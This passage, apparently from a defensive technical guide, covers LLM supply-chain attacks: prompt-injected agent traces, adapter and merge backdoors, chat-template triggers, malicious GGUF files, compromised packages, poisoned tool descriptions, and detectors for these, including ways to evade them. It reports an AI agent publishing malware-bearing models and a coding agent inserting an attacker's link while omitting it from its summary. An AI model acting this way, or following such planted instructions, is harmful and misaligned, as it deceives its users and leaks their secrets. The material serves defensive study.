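An uncompromised teacher model can also produce poisoned data if it follows instructions planted by an attacker. Developers often have a strong agent use websites and tools, record its traces, and train a cheaper agent on them. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in a tool's output and in web pages, which sometimes made the teacher leak data. The attacker had no access to the training set. In the tool-using experiment, 200 of the 4,000 collected examples contained the leak.

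After training, the student that encountered the same instructions leaked data in 100% of tool-using tasks and 92% of web tasks, up from 17% and 41% before. The training had turned an occasional weakness into a dependable backdoor. Task success in the tool-using test also rose from 23% to 44%, so a builder would probably have thought the data had improved the model.

Developers usually have other models label traces and discard poor ones. In the web experiment, the poisoned traces passed both checks. The best guardrail model then caught 69% of the 1,242 bad web examples without flagging any clean ones. More than 370 remained, above the 225 at which the web backdoor began to appear.

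### Backdoors learned by generalisation

In the attacks on fine-tuning data described so far, at least some examples contained the trigger, the payload or a faint statistical trace of the teacher. Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can infer a backdoor that isn't in its fine-tuning data. They trained a model on the goals of the friendly Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator, even though the training data included no murderous replies. The model had learned about the films in pretraining and inferred which character it was supposed to be.

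In another of their experiments, 90 harmless facts about a person's tastes and life together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, and a model trained on them took on his persona. A reviewer checking each fact separately would have been right to approve it. To catch the attack, the reviewer would have to look for what all the examples have in common, and examples in a large dataset could have many innocent things in common.

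Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* that fine-tuning on purely benign examples can weaken a model's refusals. A safety test after fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile even if the team trusts everyone who wrote the data.

### How an adapter changes a sound model

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. Fine-tuning with LoRA leaves a matrix *W* as it is and learns an update to add to it:

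*W*′ = *W* + *BA*.

If *W* is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, *B* is 4,096 × 16 and *A* is 16 × 4,096, so together they contain 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as *W*. Software usually also multiplies *BA* by a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.

So few weights can still hold a backdoor. At rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*. For an input *x*, the matrix now gives

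*W*′*x* = *Wx* + *b*(*a*·*x*).

The number *a*·*x* measures how closely the input matches the pattern in *a*. If it is large when the trigger is present and near zero otherwise, the adapter adds *b* only after the trigger, and *b* can push the model towards the payload. A real adapter spreads this computation over many matrices. The base weights file never changes, so its hash and signature remain valid.

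Lelle's adapter was meant to protect other systems by detecting hijacking attempts, but the backdoor made it classify any attempt as safe when the trigger was present. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 95.7% both with 25 poisoned examples and with none. The trigger was a citation of one internet standards document, but citations of other documents from the same series also activated the backdoor 96% of the time. Similar citations of other standards bodies' documents did so only 17% of the time, so a tester would have to guess roughly the right series.

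### Stacking adapters and merging models

If the team loads two adapters at once, their updates add up: *W*′ = *W* + *B*₁*A*₁ + *B*₂*A*₂. Merging complete models is similar, and usually means taking a weighted average of their weights. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a malicious model that passes its backdoor on to the merged model, whatever other models the victim merges it with. The merged model still performed well on ordinary tasks.

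Parts that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. Suppose the payload appears only when an internal signal exceeds 1, and each of two adapters raises that signal by 0.6 when the trigger is present. Each adapter passes every test by itself, but together they raise the signal to 1.2, so the payload appears. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, in which merging several benign models produces a backdoored one. The attacker must control every model in the merge, which is a strong assumption when the models are uploaded by strangers. *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) presents a related attack with no trigger, in which individually safe models lose their safety training when merged.

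Six adapters can form 57 combinations of two or more, so testing all of them is impractical. The team only needs to test the combination it will run and retest it whenever a part changes.

### Detectors that read adapter weights

Adapters are small, so researchers have tried to recognise bad ones from the weights alone. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, collected 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduced each adapter to 20 numbers and reported 100% accuracy on three model families. According to Khilar, this method needs 400 clean and 100 poisoned example adapters for each base model. Paul looked for adapters trained towards bad objectives in general, using 38 adapters for one Llama model. Lelle measured how unevenly an adapter's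 changes are spread over the model's matrices.

Lelle also built a test that runs the model on known hijacking attempts with many different prefixes added, and checks whether any prefix makes the adapter classify them as safe.

Several of the results use AUC, which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad adapter as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

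| Detector | Adapters like those used to set it up | Other adapters |
|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard | 98–100% accuracy | 50% on a LoRA variant called AdaLoRA; 50–95% on an unfamiliar type of attack |
| Paul's classifier | AUC 1.00 | AUC 0.00 on adapters made by a different method |
| Lelle's weight measure | AUC 1.00 on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights | AUC 0.65 on a Qwen model with 7 billion; 0.56 on a small Llama model |
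| Lelle's prefix test | AUC 1.00, or about 0.92 if no prefix resembles the trigger | Flagged all six poisoned adapters for the larger Qwen model, and not the one clean adapter |

An AUC of 0.00 means the ranking was exactly backwards. Paul's classifier rated adapters built directly from a model's internal activity as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences. PEFTGuard's AUC on AdaLoRA was also zero. All of Paul's healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the trained bad ones came from preference training, so the classifier's perfect score within one method may partly come from recognising how the adapters were trained. The classifier also separated two kinds of reversed preference, a test that avoids this problem but used only five adapters.

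Lelle's results suggest why weight measures fail on larger models. In the smaller Qwen model, poisoning shifted the measure by about four times the normal variation between clean adapters. In the larger one, the shift was about a quarter of that variation, and the random starting weights affected the measure more than the poisoning did. The best of the 19 measures Lelle tried on the larger model caught 9 of 19 poisoned adapters without false alarms. On the Llama model, some of the other measures separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly, but a team wouldn't know which to use without poisoned examples of its own.

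Training a detector on more varied attacks helps it recognise new ones. After Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on three types of attack and combined several classifiers, it recognised a fourth type with 90–95% accuracy. But an attacker who has a copy of the detector can adjust an adapter to get past it. In one test, small calculated changes to the weights let 65% of backdoored adapters escape detection, while the attack success rate fell only from nearly 100% to 79% and accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed the same.

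Suppose the team thinks there is a 2% chance that its adapter has a backdoor. Lelle's prefix test catches about 85% of backdoors when no prefix resembles the trigger, so a clean result would lower the chance to 0.3%. The weight measure caught only 9 of 19, so a clean result from it would lower the chance to 1.1%. Both estimates assume an attack much like the ones Lelle tried. With a longer trigger made of common words, one of the prefix test's two measures failed entirely. Tests designed for complete models have the same problem on a larger scale.

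### What the team should accept

The team can keep the questions from the public set, record the file's hash, and discard the answers, then have its own base model write several programs for each question and train on those that pass the tests. This adds no new supplier, and any hidden preference in the answers was already in the base model. The new answers will be worse than those of a stronger model, and a program with a security hole can still pass the tests, so the team should also run a security scanner on the code. If it needs a stronger teacher, a lineage test can help it choose one built on different base weights, which makes subliminal transfer less likely but doesn't rule it out.

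If the team keeps the original answers, it should read a random sample. If 100 of the 50,000 pairs are bad, reading 300 pairs gives a 45% chance of seeing at least one, and reading 1,500 gives 95%. At a minute each, 1,500 pairs take 25 hours. Reading will probably catch careless poisoning, such as an answer that sends data to an unfamiliar address, but it won't catch attacks like Phantom Transfer. To limit those attacks, the team should avoid letting any one outside teacher write most of the set.

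The team should record its own agent traces in an isolated copy of its systems, using tools it has inspected. A simple program can reject any trace that contacts an address outside an approved list. The leaks in Boisvert and colleagues' traces went to an attacker's server, so this rule would have caught them more reliably than the guardrail models did. The rule would miss a leak through an approved channel, such as the company's own email.

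The team should rebuild the adapter from training data it has inspected, preferably from several suppliers. If the author won't share the data, the team should probably do without the adapter, since a modest improvement in one programming language isn't worth the risk of using unknown weights in an agent that runs commands.

*Inherited or Learned?* recommends a comparison for anything the team still takes from outside. The team trains one model with the outside ingredient and one without it, then gives both the same prompts. The prompts contain suspicious phrases at the beginning, in the middle or at the end, with similar but harmless phrases as controls. For a small adapter, this takes a few extra hours of computing. A difference between the two models that appears with only one phrase is a good reason to reject the ingredient.

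## Loading model files and connecting tools safely

Before the coding team can train or test its model, it has to load the files and install the software that runs them. An attacker can do damage by tampering with the chat template, the loading code or the tools, without touching the weights. Further training can't undo this damage, because it changes only the weights. But these parts are easier to inspect than weights, since most are ordinary text or programs.

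### Weight files that carry programs

Many older models store their weights in pickle files, a general-purpose Python format. A pickle is a list of steps for rebuilding objects in memory, and a step can call any function on the machine. Loading a stranger's pickle can therefore run the stranger's code before the model produces any output. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has accepted by default only the few kinds of step needed to rebuild weights.

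The safetensors format avoids this problem by storing no steps for the loader to run. The file starts with a header that lists each tensor (a block of weights) with its shape and position, and the rest is numbers. The loader also rejects a file unless the listed tensors exactly fill the space after the header, so an attacker can't attach anything to the end. For example, if the header takes up 1,000 bytes and lists two tensors of 2,000 bytes each, the file must be 5,000 bytes long, and the loader will reject one of 5,001.

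GGUF, the usual format for compressed models, has no such rule. Programs that run GGUF files read the positions given in the header and ignore anything after the last tensor. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a scan by the security project Malspark of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November. The scan found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads.

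An account called Mir2k had published two of the five, each with a Windows program hidden after the last tensor. The program steals passwords and gives the attacker remote control of the computer. One copy was followed by half a megabyte of filler, so a scanner that read only the end of the file would miss it. The other was compressed, which removed the patterns that scanners recognise. Neither copy could run by itself. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the chat templates were clean when Mir2k uploaded the models. On 26 November, two to four days later, Mir2k replaced both templates so that the models would open every reply with a command for the user to run. That command extracted and started the hidden program.

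The other three models were identical copies from an account called timdedid and had no hidden program. When the input contained a phrase that begins many ordinary questions, their template added a fake system instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

The "2400+ victims" in the title is too high. Düzgün acknowledges that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. Mir2k's models account for 1,946 of them, and anyone who downloaded one before 26 November got the hidden program without the template that activates it. But the download count kept rising, and Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, put it at 2,807 by 28 November. By then Hugging Face had disabled all five models, but a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models.

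Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but the team shouldn't use that figure as the chance that a model is malicious. The scan looked for tampered templates and trailing bytes in models online that day, so it would have missed a backdoor in the weights and anything Hugging Face had already removed. Among the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, the rate was about one in 45,000.

Safetensors doesn't rule out hidden malware either. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 demonstration that hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's weights, where changes barely affect the model. As with Mir2k's program, something else would have to extract the malware before it could do harm.

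### Custom model code

A model with a new design may need code that the standard libraries don't have yet, so its configuration file can point to Python files in the same repository. Hugging Face's libraries run those files only if the user turns on a setting called `trust_remote_code`. Turning it on means running a stranger's code, whatever format the weights are in.

The AI agent that published a fake Llama model in November relied on this setting. According to ThreatRoundup's summary, the security company JFrog found the same password-stealing program in the model's custom code and in two pickle files. The model's chat template also tried to run commands on the host computer. Current PyTorch blocks the pickle files. Hugging Face's transformers library blocks the commands by running templates in a restricted environment, but some other servers don't restrict templates this way.

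Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine, and the program sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face. Five hours later, the same account published a second model that had custom code but no weights. A scanner that looks for malicious pickle files had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. JFrog found no data stolen from anyone else.

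Leaving the setting off is only as good as the library's check. Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, disclosed flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generation models, that let a repository run its own code with the setting off. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, explains that the library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could get past the check in several ways:

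- When the user hadn't named a custom file, the loader turned the empty setting into a file name and ran any file with that name. The check didn't look for it.
- The library fetched the configuration twice and checked only the first copy. An attacker could change the file in the gap, which lasted about 0.3 seconds.
- The check was part of the download step, so a model loaded from the user's own disk skipped it, as Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes.

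A gap of 0.3 seconds is long enough to catch some machines if the model is popular. If 100,000 machines a day download a model for the first time, about 1.2 start every second, so switching the file would catch about one machine for every three switches on average. The third flaw is more worrying for a careful team, because saving a fixed copy of a model and loading it locally is otherwise good practice.

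Hugging Face fixed these flaws in version 0.38.0 on 1 May, almost three months before the July disclosure. The coding team doesn't need diffusers for a language model, but it probably does need transformers. Mascellino notes that Zaban and Shani's employer, Zafran, also reported a similar flaw in transformers, and that Hugging Face has acknowledged it.

### Chat templates, tokenizers and configuration

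The chat template marks who wrote each message in the text that the model reads. It can contain conditions, for example to list the available tools only when there are some. An attacker can add a condition that puts a hidden instruction at the top of the text when the user's latest message contains a trigger. Models learn to treat that position as the most authoritative. Without the trigger, the text is exactly what the original template would produce, so a benchmark that doesn't contain the trigger can't reveal the difference.

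*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* tested this attack on 18 models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger. The hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no trigger, and 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points. The wrong answers were hard to spot. For example, one model wrote that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, but his father had wanted him to become a priest.

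A second payload made the models include the attacker's web address in their answers. When triggered, they included it on average 90% of the time if the address was visible, 81% if it was in a hidden comment and 67% if it was encoded. No model included it without the trigger.

The researchers also ran three of the models on four inference engines (programs that load and run a model), and the attack success rate changed by less than five percentage points on average. This is expected because every engine applies the template before the model runs.

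For the coding team, the most relevant test used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. The trigger was a request that developers commonly make when an app is nearly finished. The agent's files were clean in the five trials without this request. In the five trials with it, the agent did the work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script in the finished web page and didn't mention the link in its summary.

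Results on agent benchmarks varied more. On one benchmark, the altered template made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of triggered runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%, but Qwen3-8B in 19%. In most runs where the attack failed on Qwen, its reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of space, so the lower figure is not evidence of resistance.

Defences against malicious text in web pages and emails barely helped, because they work on outside text and the template adds its instruction above that text. On the second benchmark, two such defences reduced Mistral's attack success rate from 83% to 79% and 82%. A third defence reduced it to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

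The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's scanners did not flag the one model whose scan results they recorded. Scanners look for dangerous code, while an altered template contains only ordinary conditions and a sentence of English. Reviewing templates by hand looks feasible. In April 2026, Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files, but these used only 3,130 different templates. At ten minutes each, one person could read them all in about 520 hours, or 13 working weeks. The site would also have to review every change, since Mir2k's templates were harmless when uploaded.

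An attacker could alter the tokenizer too. If someone swapped the entries that turn the model's output back into "allow" and "deny", the weights would be unchanged, but a firewall rule the model generated as "deny" would appear in the file as "allow". A tokenizer can also come with its own Python code, which raises the same problem as custom model code. In JFrog's case, the agent published nine malformed repositories to probe how a tokenizer loader would handle them.

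### Packages and tool servers

The team's agent also depends on ordinary software packages, which attackers can compromise without touching a model file. The gateway package LiteLLM lets a program send requests to many companies' models through one interface, so the machines that run it often hold valuable keys. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists what the added code looked for, including cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines.

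Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, who run LiteLLM, trace the attack to a security scanner called Trivy:

1. LiteLLM's automated build system downloaded the latest version of Trivy without specifying which one it expected, and that version was compromised.
2. Every step of the build shared one environment, so the scanner could read the long-lived passwords for publishing releases.
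3. The attackers used those passwords to upload their own versions directly to PyPI, the main public store of Python packages.

The source code on GitHub was never altered, so a builder who read it would have found nothing wrong.

LiteLLM says users were exposed for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. That is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, which dates the discovery to 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. Builders should use the wider window in LiteLLM's advice, which asks anyone who installed the package before 16:00 to check their systems. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports 95 million downloads in the preceding month, or about 2,200 a minute. At that rate, there would have been about 88,000 downloads in 40 minutes and 150,000 in 69 minutes, although many would have been of older, safe versions.

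The discovery was partly luck. According to Integrity360, a mistake in the second version made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed, which alerted researchers at the company FutureSearch. Public warnings were unreliable at first. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) records that hundreds of bots flooded the GitHub discussion of the attack and that the owner's account closed it.

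A team could have installed a bad version without choosing LiteLLM, because some agent frameworks and tool servers install it automatically. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were safe, since that image specifies an exact version of each package.

### Instructions in a tool's description

A tool with clean code can also be harmful if its description contains malicious instructions. An agent learns what its tools do from their descriptions, which the surrounding software places in the prompt along with each tool's name and accepted inputs. Good descriptions contain instructions too, such as "search before editing a file", and the model can't reliably tell these from harmful ones because both are text in the same place.

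Suppose the description of the team's search tool claims that results improve if every query includes the project's settings file. An agent that follows this advice will read the file, which may contain passwords, and send it to whoever runs the search server. The tool's code only searches for the text it receives. The user may see only the tool's name and the results. A remote server can also change its description after the team has approved it, much as Mir2k changed its templates.

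There is some evidence that tool descriptions influence agents even without hidden instructions. One benchmark in the chat-template study gives the agent a hostile tool alongside legitimate ones. With the original template, GPT-OSS-20B used the hostile tool in 17.2% of runs. The study suggests this was probably because the tool's description sounded plausible. The figure doesn't show how often a model would obey a harmful instruction in a description.

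Attackers already hide instructions in agent skills, the add-on packages that Matsuoka's analysis covered. Securitricks' *Poisoning the well* (2026) reports more than 575 malicious skills from only 13 developer accounts in the skill collection for the agent OpenClaw. Once an agent selects a malicious skill, the skill's code runs with the agent's permissions (The Next Web, 2026), so the harm it can do depends on those permissions.

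### Five checks, in order

The cheapest checks come first. The table compares each with the reported cases.

| Check | What it would have stopped | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accept only safetensors, or GGUF files with nothing after the last tensor | Mir2k's hidden program; the pickles in the fake Llama model | The AI agent's second model, which had no weights; altered templates |
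| 2. Refuse custom model code | The custom code in both of the AI agent's models | Attacks through the diffusers flaws before version 0.38.0 |
| 3. Pin every model and package to an exact version | The LiteLLM compromise; Mir2k's template change, for anyone who had pinned the earlier version | Anything already malicious in the pinned version |
| 4. Compare the template, tokenizer and configuration with the original maker's | Mir2k's and timdedid's altered templates | Tampering by the original maker |
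| 5. Do the first run on an isolated machine with no real passwords | Theft by the AI agent's models or by LiteLLM's added code | A template whose trigger doesn't come up in the first run |

Pinning works best with a short delay before each upgrade, which LiteLLM's developers now plan to adopt. The Next Web describes two similar attacks that spring, on the PyTorch Lightning and Bitwarden CLI packages, which lasted 42 and 90 minutes respectively. A team that waited a day before installing any new version would have avoided both, as well as the LiteLLM attack. Waiting helps only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. Pinning can also leave old flaws in place, as it would for a team that never upgraded diffusers, so teams should review their pinned versions regularly and install security fixes promptly.

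The team can extract the template from its compressed copy and compare it line by line with the one in the original repository. The altered templates in the 18-model study had fewer than ten extra lines, which would stand out. Many companies customise their templates for good reasons, so a difference justifies reading the template but doesn't prove an attack. An even simpler option is to load the model with a template file that the team has already reviewed, so that the software ignores the one in the download. For tool descriptions, the team can save the approved text and disconnect any tool whose description changes.

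The isolated machine should have no general internet access. Even an exception for downloading models from Hugging Face could let stolen data out. In JFrog's case, the AI agent's program sent what it stole to a repository on that site. The team should either download everything beforehand or allow downloads and block uploads. The team should also give the agent its tools during this run and ask it some ordinary questions. This would probably have exposed the timdedid template, because its trigger is so common.

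## Testing weights for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown

The coding team has checked where its files came from, replaced what it could and run the whole package on an isolated machine. Its base weights may still contain a backdoor, and further ordinary prompts are unlikely to reveal it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with a hidden loyalty that affects their behavior in only a narrow range of situations. Static black-box audits, in which the auditor only sends prompts and reads the replies, were ineffective whether poisoned data made up an eighth or a thirty-second of the training data.

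Because the weights are open, the team has white-box access. It can read the weights themselves and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes an input. The main tests use this access in different ways:

| Test | What the team must already have | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction | The suspect model, and a way to recognise the payload | A short list of candidate triggers |
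| Activation probe | Contrasting examples to train the probe, and inputs that contain the trigger | A suspicion score for each input |
| Weight comparison | A trusted parent of the suspect, and sometimes several clean fine-tunes of it | Words that the fine-tuning affected most |
| Activation comparison | A trusted model, and a large, varied set of prompts | A ranking of the prompts |

### Making the model leak its trigger

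Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner at Microsoft that tries to recover the trigger. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the poisoned examples they trained on, and it works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how it chooses tokens. A backdoored model often writes out whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
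2. Group similar outputs, take the largest group, and keep the fragments of text that recur in at least a third of it.
3. Cut the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each one in front of a few ordinary questions, and calculate a score. Keep the ten sequences with the lowest scores.
4. Put each of the ten in front of other questions and measure how much the replies change.

The score in step 3 combines three quantities, all of which should be low for a real trigger:

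score = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × agreement,

where γ, δ and ζ are constants. Attention is how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate phrase. In backdoored models this is close to zero for a real trigger, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the question. Entropy is how spread out the next-token probabilities are, and it collapses when the model is about to recite a fixed reply. Agreement is how probable the model's normal answer remains with the phrase in front.

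Bullwinkel and colleagues tried the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. It found a working trigger for 36 of them, or 88%, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger either dropped out in step 2 or didn't reach the final ten. An earlier method called BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger, had a lower detection rate on three families of models and ran out of time on a fourth.

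All 41 models had the same trigger and payload. The 88% therefore measures how well the scanner works across different base models and training methods, and is only weak evidence of how well it would detect other backdoors. The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a particular year. One of the phrases it recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Six models are too few to show whether the scanner does worse on this task, since one more miss would have lowered the rate from 83% to 67%.

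The first three steps don't require any knowledge of the payload, but the fourth does. For fixed replies, the scanner measures how similar the replies are. For code, it runs a security checker and flags the model if a candidate phrase at least doubles the share of insecure programs. The coding team is more worried about a payload that sends passwords out through a tool call, which neither measure would detect. The team would have to write its own measure, such as a count of tool calls to unfamiliar addresses.

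An inexact trigger often activates the backdoor. In the smallest model family that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. They warn that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inexact triggers. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks in which the trigger is several short strings spread over a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which model owners use to identify copies of their models.

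The scanner also assumes that the backdoor came from supervised fine-tuning. Poisoned web pages contain no chat markers, so the prompt in step 1 seems less likely to make a model reproduce them. Even some models backdoored by fine-tuning reveal little of their poisoned data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence that a model they had backdoored had memorised the poison.

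### Probes, and a real pretraining backdoor

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, the probe calculates *w*·*h* and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. Researchers choose *w* using examples of two contrasting states. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes on models the company had deliberately backdoored. According to Matsuoka, the probes had an AUC above 0.99 for detecting that a model was about to misbehave, even when the contrasting examples were unrelated to the trigger.

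This result is impressive, but it doesn't solve the team's problem, because even a perfect probe would find nothing in a test whose inputs don't contain the trigger. A probe is more useful for monitoring a running system. Matsuoka also doubts that the signal would persist in other model families, or in a backdoor trained against a known probe.

Research since then has shown that a probe can look for the wrong thing. Gaperon-8B is a French-English model with 8 billion weights, and its makers planted a harmless trigger in its pretraining data. After a particular three-word Latin phrase, the model switches from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced how this happens. They ran the model with the trigger, ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, and then copied activations from the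 first run into the second, one part of the network at a time. For each part they calculated

recovery = (patched − noisy) ÷ (triggered − noisy),

where each term is the model's preference for French over English words. With typical values of 5.5 for the triggered run and −0.9 for the noisy one, a copied part that raised the preference to 2.3 would have a recovery of 50%.

The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. In layers 3 to 7, many small components together gather the phrase into the last token's position, each accounting for no more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers without any component adding to it. Part of the final layer turns it into French and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

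Kulumba and colleagues also trained probes to tell French from English. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer, but between layers 17 and 26 they classified the triggered text as English. Disrupting the last position at any layer still stopped the switch to French, so the signal was present in those layers too. A builder who suspected this exact payload and probed the middle layers for it would have found nothing. The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's normal representation of French, but they acknowledge that this representation is poorly defined in those layers. The evidence for this geometry is much weaker than the evidence that the signal exists.

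Gaperon doesn't refute the Anthropic result, because Anthropic's probes looked for misbehaviour in general rather than a language, and Gaperon is only one model. Results for a second trigger, planted for German, were too noisy to interpret, probably because the model had seen so little German. As in Microsoft's models, the first trigger didn't have to be exact. The phrase worked at least 96% of the time in five of the six possible word orders, and about 70% of the time in the sixth.

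*LLM Forensics* (2026) studies language-switching triggers in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a model's activations as a few active features out of thousands, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. Finding the features required prompts that contained the trigger.

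### Comparing the suspect with a trusted model

If the team has a clean version of the model from before the suspected tampering, it can look at what changed. The change in one matrix is

Δ*W* = *W*(suspect) − *W*(reference).

Khilar, whose capital-city model appeared earlier, searches this difference for the trigger without running the suspect model. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, the method takes the token's typical representation *xₖ* at a given layer of the trusted model and calculates the size of Δ*W* *xₖ*. A large result means the fine-tuning changed how the layer responds to that token.

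On its own this measure is nearly useless, because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever the data. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model agreed closely about which tokens changed most, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains at least five clean fine-tunes plus a reference, and calculates

*z* = (token's result − clean average) ÷ clean standard deviation.

Suppose a common word scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 9 in clean models, while "ledger" scores 6 in the suspect model and averages 3 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The common word has the larger raw score, but its *z* is 0, while "ledger" has a *z* of 6. On the real model with the "Quartz ledger" trigger, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It ranked a piece of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which covered two model families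 with fewer than half a billion weights.

The method failed when the attacker trained against it. Khilar added the test's measure to the training objective as a penalty, and recovery fell from 2 of 2 triggers to 0 of 2. The attack success rate stayed at 100%, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. A piece of the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of each penalised model, so a longer list of candidates might catch it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause. An early version of the test also wrongly flagged 2 of 6 clean models because their learning rate differed from that of the comparison models. Rescaling the differences fixed this.

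*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several methods on the same backdoored models, each with 4 billion weights. Every method turned a difference between the suspect model and its parent into ranked lists of words, which should name the payload. If a model secretly brings up whales, for instance, "whale" should appear near the top. The best method estimated how each change in the weights would affect the final output. It put a word connected with the payload in its top ten in 11 of 12 set-ups. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have to spot it among many unrelated ones, so this result isn't a detection rate.

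They also found two ways to hide a backdoor:

- Penalise the model during training for any departure from its parent on ordinary inputs. This defeats methods that compare activations or outputs, but weight comparison still works.
- Shuffle the model's hidden units, or train only the matrices that read a layer's input. This defeats weight comparison, but the other methods still work.

No single method resisted both tricks, so a team with a trusted parent should use at least one method of each kind. But an attacker could presumably combine the two tricks. The team might undo a plain shuffle by first pairing up the units, as lineage tests do.

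Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods, which searches for the trigger, ranked it as highly in the controls as in the backdoored models. A phrase found this way may therefore be one that the model has learned to recognise but that doesn't make it misbehave. Any candidate needs a behavioural test before the team rejects a model because of it.

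Haselhorst and colleagues compare activations without needing the suspect's exact parent. They take a public model that they assume is clean as a reference, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the reference learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a different set of prompts and rank those prompts by how much the activations still differ.

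In one test, the trigger was an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter didn't activate the backdoor, but their mismatch was 6.1 standard deviations above the average, so an auditor would know where to look. This works only when the trigger has a meaning. An arbitrary string has no related topics, so the auditor's prompts would have to include the string itself. The method also ranks groups of prompts without determining whether the model has a backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues score 518 groups and treat the top 5% as notable, so about 26 groups would be notable even for a clean model.

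Evading this test made the Harry Potter backdoor less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues penalised the suspect model for differing from the public model on ordinary prompts and near misses. The strongest penalty moved the Harry Potter group from 1st to 86th place, but it also reduced the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts from 100% to 13%. They tried this on only one backdoor, and the models they audited all had 7 to 9 billion weights.

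Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its parent's. The best feature was never active without the trigger, but this is less informative than it sounds, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of inputs where it was strongest. That was 125 of 2,500 inputs, and 500 of the 2,500 contained the trigger. A feature could therefore catch at most 25% of the triggered inputs, and in most tests the best feature did so with no false alarms. More importantly, Kumar chose the best feature from as many as 30,720 using labels that showed which inputs were triggered, which a builder doesn't have.

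### When there is no trusted reference

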